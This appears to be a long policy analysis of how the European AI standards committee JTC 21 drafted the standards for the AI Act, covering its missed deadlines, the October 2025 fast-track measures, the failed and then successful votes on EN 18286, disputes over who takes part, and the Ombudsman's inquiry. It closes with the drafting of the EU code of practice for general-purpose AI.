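| Office Open XML | Microsoft would have a format but no ISO standard | Opponents |
| Encrypted Media Extensions | Browsers would keep a feature they already had | Supporters of copy protection |
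| Simon and Speck | The standard would not include the ciphers | Objectors |

Office Open XML fits the pattern least well, because its opponents would have been content to have no standard and still lost. The pattern also comes from only four cases, so it is a hypothesis to test on less famous disputes.

For AI standards in Europe, it is less obvious who can wait without harm. Without a standard, providers would still have to meet their duties under the AI Act but would have no presumption of conformity, which should give them more reason to settle than companies had in the NTIA talks. But a company that expects the high-risk rules to be postponed again may be in no hurry to accommodate an objection.

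## The European AI standards committee

JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the AI Act, missed two deadlines in 2025. That October, the boards above it assigned a small group to finish six late drafts and decided that any draft that passed its first national vote would not need a second. Several people leading the drafting protested. The first standard then failed its national vote, three months after its working group had unanimously agreed on the text.

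### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The European Commission first requested standards in May 2023, a date its research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes as "well in advance" of the AI Act's adoption. Until the Act was published in July 2024, experts were drafting standards for a law that could still change. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission wants standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

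The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces a newsletter on this work, and a JTC 21 task group reviews its contents. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context", and had adopted a project for a European standard on quality management. These choices left the committee free to follow the Act closely, but it had to negotiate more of the wording itself.

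The first deadline, April 2025, passed without a finished standard. That spring, the standards bodies said the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In June the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act and, according to the European Parliament briefing, set a new deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed. Since the standards bodies had already said they could not finish by then, the second missed deadline is weak evidence of how well JTC 21 was working.

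### Explanations for the delay

The standards bodies told Kroet that the extra time would let the standards reflect the state of the art and "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders". At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, however, Commission officials said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Commission was also asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art". Smith pointed out that other European standards have been late, including one for cement whose revision has taken more than a decade. Cement is a mature technology, so new science can't be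 the only reason for such delays.

JTC 21 faced both a shortage of expertise and disagreement in late 2025. A shortage of expertise should leave a group with too little text to discuss, while disagreement should leave it with plenty of text and many objections. According to ETUC's December newsletter, the draft on datasets needed more contributions, while the group working on risk management was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions. The consensus rule is therefore a plausible cause of delay for the risk management draft, but a much weaker explanation for the datasets draft.

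### How silence settles a comment

The group handles comments on a draft through a written form of consensus by absence of objection. The draft's editor proposes an answer to each comment, and the group circulates the answers with a deadline for requests to reconsider them. It then discusses those requests at a meeting. Answers that nobody challenges appear to stand.

According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the group circulated the editor's answers for the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in December 2025, accepted requests until 4 January and reviewed them on 7 and 9 January. An expert who sent no request may have accepted the answers or been away for the holidays.

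### The measures of October 2025

As a first step, on 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees their standards programme, postponed any new AI project that was not part of the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter.

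Between 14 and 16 October the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two more unusual measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes both.

The first was a request to JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the work to finalise six of the most delayed drafts. The relevant working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry.

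The second measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish the draft without a formal vote if the national standards bodies' vote in the enquiry was positive. They would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication.

| Stage | Ordinary route | Under the October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Any expert in the working group can object | The small group finalises six of the drafts |
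| Before the enquiry | The working group tries to resolve the remaining objections | For those six, the working group can send final comments |
| Public enquiry | National bodies comment and vote | No change |
| After a positive enquiry | The committee can change the text in response to comments | Comments wait for the next version |
| Formal vote | National bodies can reject the text | No vote if the enquiry was positive |
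| Before citation | The Commission can decline to cite the standard | No change |
| After citation | A member state or the European Parliament can object formally | No change |

Experts outside the small group lost most of their power to hold up the six drafts. The working group could still comment, but CEN and CENELEC did not say that the working group had to agree to the result. By contrast, an IETF design team needs the whole working group's approval for its proposal.

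A national body that likes a draft but thinks one clause is dangerous could ordinarily vote yes, explain the problem in a comment, and vote no later if the committee did not fix the clause. Under the second measure, a yes vote would help to publish the clause as it stood, so the national body would have to vote against the whole draft to have a chance of changing the first edition. If several countries disliked different clauses, a draft that all of them broadly supported could fail.

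Saving an objection for the enquiry also became less useful to experts. Even if a national body agreed to submit it and the committee found it convincing, the wording could still take legal effect before anyone changed it.

The Commission gained influence over the drafts at about the same time. At the November plenary it confirmed that, before the enquiry, it would check whether every requested standard was fit for citation in the Official Journal. An official who finds a legal problem at that stage has much more power than an expert who dislikes a clause, because a standard the Commission will not cite is of little use for the presumption of conformity.

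### The project leaders' protest

Leaders of several of the AI standards wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus-building process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they thought that handing the most delayed drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Because they were in charge of drafts, they knew the reasons for the delay and also stood to lose control over the text.

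MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported CEN and CENELEC's reply on the same day, 23 October. They called the decision exceptional and said it would ensure timely delivery. In their published update, they said they had consulted their institutional partners and the bodies representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups. They also argued that the drafting group would keep the process open, because the working groups would see each draft and everyone could comment at the enquiry.

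The reply addressed the complaint about access better than the one about consensus, because being able to comment on a text gives a person less power than being able to prevent agreement through sustained opposition. The reply also relied on the enquiry as a safeguard, but the second measure reduced what an enquiry comment could achieve.

Whether the boards broke their own rules is harder to judge. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman's inquiry, in an annex to the European Commission's reply, that their regulations provide for a public enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote". Publishing without the vote departs from that procedure, but the boards may have the power to grant exceptions.

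JTC 21's chair responded to experts' concerns with an implementation plan, which he or she prepared with the convenors and project leaders. In January 2026, working groups were still considering requests for reconsideration, including on both parts of the trustworthiness standard. ETUC described the text sent to the Commission as the "final Working Group version". The measures may therefore have changed the drafting less than the October announcement suggested. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith described heated debates among experts over working methods and participation rules, and thought they reflected a tension between speed and broad consensus.

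### The Commission's review of the drafts

The Commission had already examined all the drafts in February 2025, eight months before the measures. About a dozen officials from its AI departments and the Joint Research Centre used a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for assessing harmonised standards. Under the checklist, a standard should fit the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce.

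The main problems were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards worked together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not list the problems in each draft.

Consensus may explain why the standards set general duties to test, since experts who cannot agree on a precise test can often agree on a general duty. But experts who agree completely may also write a general duty if nobody has yet developed a reliable test. The poor fit between the standards is easier to explain by how JTC 21 divided the work between several groups. The committee later set up a technical coherence forum to look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms.

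### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose would have saved a lot of drafting. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because its overall objective and its understanding of "risk" differed from the Act's.

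ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, and organisations apply this to their own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a company sells software that wrongly rejects many older job applicants. If the applicants never find out, the company may see little risk to its business. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not the company suffers.

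The October 2025 draft of the European standard shows how the objective changed. According to the sample in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), quality here can mean compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows that international standard can look for work to reuse.

The law therefore best explains the separate European standard. ISO and IEC had already produced a text by consensus, but the Commission found that it did not meet the requirements of Article 17. CEN and CENELEC still put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry for adoption as a European standard, from November 2025 to February 2026, but did not intend it to bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

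### EN 18286 from agreement to citation

The working group for the quality management standard, EN 18286, unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The draft failed on both required measures: the number of national bodies in favour and the population of their countries. The committee received 1,288 comments.

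This vote is the closest thing to a direct test of declared consensus on an AI standard, and on its face the result is bad for the practice. A convenor had found no opposition in the room, but too few of the national bodies that appoint the experts approved the text. This is what one would expect if experts save their objections for a vote they have a better chance of winning.

The experts in the working group may still have been sincere. National committees also include people who do not attend the European meetings, and some of them may have first read the text closely during the enquiry. The draft was about 55 pages long and received roughly 23 comments per page, though some were probably duplicates or wording corrections. National bodies also could not easily know how the whole set of standards would work. For example, the draft referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard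 for more on fundamental rights, but that standard was still a working draft.

The October measures may have contributed to the failure. A national body that would normally have voted yes with comments now had a reason to vote no, since a positive result could have prevented further changes to the text before the first edition. ETUC's report gives neither the votes by country nor the reasons for them. This explanation would be supported if the no votes came mainly with a few specific requests and the same countries approved the text once the committee had granted those requests. Fundamental complaints about the whole draft would instead suggest that the working group had missed serious opposition.

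Because the vote was negative, the shortcut did not apply, and the comments could still change the first edition. The project editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to discuss requests to reconsider those answers. Discussing all 1,288 comments in five eight-hour days would have left less than two minutes for each, so the group had good reason to discuss only the challenged answers.

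The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 and the standard passed, though the catalogue entry does not give the count. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomed the standard as strengthening safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and said its experts had contributed from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

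According to public descriptions of the scope, the October 2025 draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope omits improvement and adds that the standard is intended primarily for organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service, and that it is not specific to any sector.

The first change could weaken the standard, but the scope alone does not show whether the committee also removed the draft's separate clause on improvement. The second change brings the scope closer to Article 17, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. This change may have had little to do with the national vote. JTC 21 had approved very similar wording for both parts of its trustworthiness standard by November 2025, so the committee was probably making its scopes consistent.

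### The other standards in late 2026

The boards' target of the last quarter of 2026 was too optimistic. In October, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard published for the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but many of these are outside the Commission's request.

| Standard | Position in winter 2025–26 | Later progress |
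|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Working group finished its draft in December | Submitted for enquiry in a draft dated May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry planned for 23 January | Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry planned for 11 February | Still in development in October 2026 |
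| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Major redraft after the Commission's review | Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026 |
| Bias and datasets (prEN 18283 and prEN 18284) | Experts revising the drafts after a January workshop | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026 |

The risk management draft, whose enquiry version is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), took about five months to get from the working group to the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, appeared about five months after its planned enquiry date. During these gaps, the Commission carried out its checks, a revised scope for the risk management draft was approved, and the drafts were probably translated and corrected. The working group had already finished, so neither gap was mainly a delay in getting it to agree.

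The working group on the cybersecurity draft shared it with the Commission in the autumn of 2025. The Commission identified improvements the draft would need before it could bring a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team then began what ETUC called a comprehensive redrafting exercise. The draft had reached public comment by mid-2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026).

### What shaped the disputed features

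Consensus can weaken a standard if experts remove whatever anyone opposes, but the mix of participants, the legal mandate or immature science can have a similar effect on the wording. The cybersecurity redraft and the decision to write a separate quality management standard both came from the Commission's reading of the law. Other features of the texts are harder to explain.

*AI Risk Management*, an entry from Germany's national standards body, DIN, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the risk management draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider of software that screens job applicants could therefore choose a more lenient criterion than a competitor if it could justify the choice.

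The AI Act requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable but gives no level, and the draft leaves the provider to choose one. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* explains that the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. No established method puts an injury and an unfair refusal of a loan on the same scale. The need for consensus may also explain this choice, since companies and consumer groups might never agree on a number but can agree that a provider must choose one. Industry participants also have an interest in setting their own criteria.

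ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk without specifying the levels, in nearly the same words as JTC 21's standard. JTC 21 seems to have followed an existing approach to product safety. The law and the wide range of AI systems explain the missing levels better than anything specific to how JTC 21 makes decisions, although experts also wrote the medical standard by consensus.

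The missing catalogue of risks is better evidence that procedure affected content. Experts had contributed material for the catalogue, but the working group set it aside to speed up the risk management standard and planned to return to it in 2026. The Luxembourg list now includes a technical report with a checklist for AI risk management, which may be the catalogue's successor. A technical report gives guidance, so it would have less force than requirements in the standard.

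Time pressure was the direct cause of the group dropping the catalogue of risks, since ETUC says the group wanted to work faster. The need for consensus probably made the catalogue slower to agree on, because someone could have disputed each risk listed. A majority vote could have settled those disputes sooner, but a group with only months left might have dropped the catalogue under any decision rule.

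The evidence is weakest on consultation with people affected by AI. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", so it offers guidance but creates no requirement. Companies might have resisted a duty to consult, or consumer and labour representatives might have accepted an annex because they expected to lose an argument for a requirement. The working group may also have just followed the law, since Article 17 does not list this consultation as part of a quality management system. Earlier drafts and comments could show whether anyone proposed a requirement and who opposed it, but CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.

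Immature science is a more convincing explanation for bias and data quality. The groups had to decide how to measure whether a dataset is representative, and when a difference between groups of people counts as unwanted bias. The right answer depends heavily on the use. A dataset that represents hospital patients well may be useless for judging how a system treats healthy people. A lack of contributors made the task harder, and a different decision rule would not have produced the missing text.

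### Speed and the postponed rules

EN 18286 took about 41 months from the Commission's first request to its citation:

| Step | Dates | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to a project | May 2023 to September 2024 | 16 months |
| Drafting until the working group agreed | September 2024 to October 2025 | 13 months |
| Preparing and holding the enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
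| Answering comments and the formal vote | January to June 2026 | 5 months |
| Adoption, the Commission's assessment and citation | June to October 2026 | 4 months |

JTC 21 may have adopted the project somewhat before September 2024, and experts had probably discussed the subject earlier. Even so, seeking agreement in the working group took at most about a third of the time after the project began to take shape. The longest step came before the committee had a formal project. Skipping the comment stage and formal vote would have saved up to five months, but it would have meant publishing the text without acting on the 1,288 comments it attracted.

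Lawmakers gave the committee much more time than that. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the AI Act to postpone many of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original 2026 deadline, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

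The missing standards were one reason for the 16-month postponement, but some EU countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, so the full delay cannot be attributed to consensus. The postponement gave providers more time to prepare, but job applicants, borrowers and others had to wait longer for the protection of the high-risk rules.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. That would have given any company that preferred to wait a reason to prolong the committee's work. The adopted law sets calendar dates instead, which weakens that incentive.

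The risk management standard could still be ready before the new start date for the first high-risk rules. Germany's public comment period on the draft ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 took just under nine months from the close of its enquiry to citation, including the extra work after the failed vote. If the European enquiry on risk management closed at about the same time as the German one and the remaining steps took as long, the Commission would cite the standard in early August 2027. Providers would then have about four months to apply it before those rules take effect.

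## Who takes part, and what outsiders can see

The working group agreed unanimously on EN 18286, but only experts who took part could object within the group. A charity that could not afford to send anyone did not have that chance. Silence is evidence of agreement only if the people a clause affects, or someone speaking for them, are present and able to speak. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is true of JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish who its experts work for.

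### Two counts of the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of 143 JTC 21 members came from companies or consultancies. The committee's Inclusiveness Task Group launched a questionnaire two months later. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

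| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness Task Group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Who classified the experts | A campaign group | Experts answering a questionnaire |
| People counted | 143 | No public figure |
| Largest block | Companies and consultancies | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |
| Its share | 55% | "More than half" |

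The two blocks cannot both be a majority of the same people sorted in the same way, but a small difference in the categories could produce both results. Fifty-five per cent of 143 is about 78 people, which leaves 65. If seven of the 78 were self-employed consultants who described themselves as "independent", counting them with the other block would change the totals to 71 and 72 and give that block the majority. Some of those consultants might advise AI companies, which helps explain why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients.

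Small firms are also hard to classify. ETUC listed Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents them, as part of civil society at the November 2025 plenary, but SBS could reasonably count as business instead.

The response rate could matter as much as the categories. Suppose the committee had 200 experts, 110 of them from companies and consultancies. If 40 per cent of those 110 and 60 per cent of the other 90 answered the questionnaire, the task group would receive 44 replies from companies and consultancies and 54 from everyone else. The smaller group would then make up 55 per cent of the replies. The Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the response rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

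The two counts may also have covered different people. The committee seems to have grown, since ETUC reported over 160 participants at the May 2025 plenary and about 200 people registered for the one in November. An EU project that pays experts to take part in JTC 21 closed a call for applicants on 27 March 2025, after Corporate Europe Observatory published its count.

Different categories are probably the simplest explanation, because so few people would have to move between them. Publishing the questionnaire's results would help settle the matter. In September 2025 ETUC reported that the results had appeared internally in August and promised a synthesis in the next newsletter. The November issue did not contain one, and the December issue listed the questionnaire's topics, including gender, experience and time commitments, but gave no percentages.

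The Commission has no official statistics either. The membership list on the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

Even an accurate headcount would be only a rough guide to who is present when the convenor asks for objections. A company might send four full-time experts while a university's only expert attends one meeting in three. Participants in the November plenary came from 22 European countries, but CEN and CENELEC have members in 34, so about a third of the countries whose national bodies can vote on a standard had nobody registered. Some of their experts may have joined working group meetings online.

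### Four publicly funded organisations

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that might otherwise be missing from standards committees. They are often called Annex III organisations, after the part of the 2012 standardisation regulation that sets the conditions for funding them. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives their average yearly grants and describes their roles in JTC 21:

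| Organisation | Interest | Average yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the Inclusiveness Task Group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the Inclusiveness Task Group and works in several others |

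The grants cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. ETUC's experts also work on standards for hairdressers' gloves, face masks and wind turbines.

SBS convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286 and the risk management draft, so large companies do not control every influential position. But a convenor is supposed to judge the whole group's views, and may find it awkward to argue for small firms at the same time.

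According to CEN and CENELEC's training slides, *Annex III Organizations* (2026), the four can join any working group with the same rights as other experts, read its documents, and comment at the public enquiry and during the formal vote. They cannot vote, but they can submit an "opinion" for or against a draft. National bodies see this opinion while the ballot is open, but it does not affect the result. In the same slides, ETUC says this right has "limited teeth" and that it rarely submits opinions. An unfavourable opinion still leaves a record of opposition that a country's yes vote would hide.

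These organisations have to persuade national bodies to change the result, and ETUC says it does not have 34 experts to send to them. It has 14 to 17 experts for all subjects, and the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to coordinate them. ANEC has tried to build a national presence with a foundation-funded task force of nine people in eight countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain. Those countries have roughly 38 per cent of the total population of CEN and CENELEC members. Their national bodies could block a standard under the population rule if they all voted against it, but one consumer representative will seldom decide how a national committee votes.

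### The cost of attending and objecting

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) calls the business model of standardisation "pay to play". A company that sends an expert can expect a return, since it has to comply with the standards to sell its products, but a trade union gets no such return. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether ETUC has an expert who could contribute, and whether it can afford the work for several years. It concludes that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part.

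ETUC would benefit from more funding, so its account needs some support from other sources. The Commission evaluated the 2012 regulation in 2025, using questionnaires and interviews with the groups involved. It found that EU grants offset most of the four organisations' costs, but that long procedures, the cost of participation and a lack of skills in standardisation still made their work difficult. Both accounts can be right, because a grant may cover the committees an organisation joins but not the ones it turns down.

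Taking part involves reading comments on drafts as well as attending meetings. According to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter, the committee drafts on risk management and quality management drew more than 1,300 and 1,100 comments respectively. At one minute each, an expert would need at least 40 hours to read them, and more time to ask the group to reconsider any of its answers. A large company can divide the reading among several people. ETUC reported in April 2025 that JTC 21 had issued a health and safety paper in March with advice on managing stress from heavy workloads, so the burden was evidently not confined to a few small charities.

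In the simple model of objecting, all this raises the burden *c*. An expert from a consumer group may let a bad clause pass because another draft contains a worse one. No published survey appears to cover whether JTC 21's experts have kept objections to themselves, so how often this happens is unknown. The Inclusiveness Task Group could add a question about this to its next questionnaire. AFNOR, the French national standards body, has also been asking people, including some who are not active in JTC 21, about obstacles to taking part.

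ETUC has an automatic right to join European committees but not ISO ones, and ISO and IEC lead the work on one of the AI logging standards. A consumer or union expert who wants to influence that standard early may therefore need a place in a national delegation.

A union may also stay away because it thinks a subject should not have a standard at all. ETUC's slides give managing employees' performance as an example of work that reaches the limits of standardisation, because employers and unions negotiate such matters. The EESC, an EU advisory body that includes employers and unions, similarly insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not interfere with working conditions or collective bargaining. If a union stays away for this reason, a convenor would be wrong to take its silence as agreement.

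### What CEN and CENELEC keep closed

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. The public first sees a draft at the enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment.

At the start of each meeting, the convenor or chair presents a code of conduct, which also limits what experts may repeat. If they use information that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. For example, if the minutes do not say which company argued against a test, an expert could not name the company to a journalist without consent.

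Five officials from the Commission unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to the platform that holds JTC 21's papers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, asked the Commission for minutes and experts' affiliations but got neither. The Commission said it did not hold the affiliations. The EU's access law covers documents that an institution holds, so it may not cover papers that officials can read on someone else's platform. The group could have asked the Commission to review the refusal but did not.

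CEN and CENELEC have made some information public. JTC 21 has a website, and about 500 people subscribe to the newsletter that ETUC coordinates. Outsiders learned much of what they know about the committee from that newsletter, including the unanimous agreement on EN 18286 and the failed vote that followed. The newsletter summarises progress but does not record who objected to a clause or how the convenor answered.

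### The case for confidentiality

Privacy can help experts speak frankly. When competitors cannot publicly repeat what they hear, an engineer might admit that an employer's product would fail a proposed test. Confidentiality could even reduce hidden dissent within the group. Novak's interviews in the Council suggest that publishing positions may lead people to hide their dissent, since ministers there sometimes voted yes to keep their defeats out of the published record.

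The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that it must therefore refuse access unless there is an overriding public interest. Experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies, which sell the finished standards. A free draft nearly identical to the final text could reduce those sales.

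Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission. The Commission replied that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that this requirement would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts, but it does not apply to disclosure, because a company's expert could take part and still have to name their employer.

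The commercial argument for confidentiality is strongest for the text of a draft. It is weakest for a list of participants' employers, since publishing one is unlikely to reduce sales of the standard. The need for candour is a reason not to attribute remarks to individuals, and the Commission has also cited personal data protection. Neither concern prevents CEN and CENELEC from publishing the number of experts from each type of organisation.

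Minutes are harder to publish because they may quote draft wording or show who said what. CEN and CENELEC could publish a version without names that lists the disputed issues and the reasons for each decision. In a small group, though, people might still guess who objected.

### Two court rulings

The argument for openness relies partly on the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that these standards are part of EU law. It also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

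In *Public.Resource.Org*, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that these principles should also apply to how experts write the standards. The Commission disagrees, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, because the presumption of conformity begins then. Drafts, experts' contributions and minutes have no such effect, so the Commission holds that the 2024 ruling does not require their disclosure.

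The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a more cautious view of the ruling in April 2026. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the Commission is right about them.

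The Official Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so the standard's final text is part of EU law even under the Commission's interpretation. Someone who wants to know why the experts chose a particular requirement would still need the earlier drafts and the minutes.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

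European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She wrote that the standards would involve both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should work.

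The letter also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produced them. Anjinho thought this was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission said the quotation was incomplete and accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC also had to report on their progress every six months, including on how they had helped small firms and groups representing society to take part.

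The reply did not settle the question of transparency. In April Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

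The decision concerns only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. It does not establish that JTC 21 has a fair balance of interests or that its convenors judged objections well. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding.

The Commission could start with the six-monthly reports, which already have to cover participation. It could ask CEN and CENELEC to include the number of experts from each type of organisation, with clear categories and a response rate, and then publish the figures. This would help resolve the dispute over the two counts without revealing anyone's draft wording or remarks.

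Lawmakers could go further by including a disclosure rule in the regulation that the Commission proposed on 7 October 2026 to replace the 2012 one. Such a rule could bind CEN and CENELEC directly. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standard-setting and more representation for smaller companies. The EESC has called for clearer governance of technical committees and for funding to help unions, small firms and civil society take part.

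## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Independent experts read comments from participants and wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies then decided whether to sign it. Participants could not delay the text by maintaining an objection, as an expert on a European standards committee can.

### Who wrote the code and who commented

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out the procedure. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It would appoint academics or other independent experts as chairs, and admit model providers, other companies, civil society groups, rightsholders' organisations and academics as participants. Chairs could have no financial interest that might affect their independence, and both chairs and participants were unpaid.

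Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The nine leaders of the systemic-risk groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the safety and security chapter.

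| Stage | Published | Deadline for written comments | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | About 480, by subtraction |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The first three counts come from the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and total 1,117. A later Commission Q&A gives a total of over 1,600, which leaves about 480 for the last round if both documents count the same things. The number of participants is less certain. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, but the Q&A gives over 1,400 participants. More people may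 have joined later, or the Commission may have counted more broadly.

The chairs had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second, so they would have needed to deal with about 17 submissions a day. They warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that a passage might be unchanged because they had not got to it yet. A participant who saw no response in December to an objection therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet considered it.

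### No test of consensus

In its call, the AI Office expected participants to look for "common ground", which it considered essential for reaching consensus. The call did not define consensus, assign anyone to declare it, or give participants a way to prevent it. The chairs were to "synthesise" the comments and draft the text, which had to reflect the submissions only "as far as possible".

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wrote that they were striving for "broad agreement" on the code's structure and principles. They repeated this aim in the second draft but left it out of the third draft's drafting plan.

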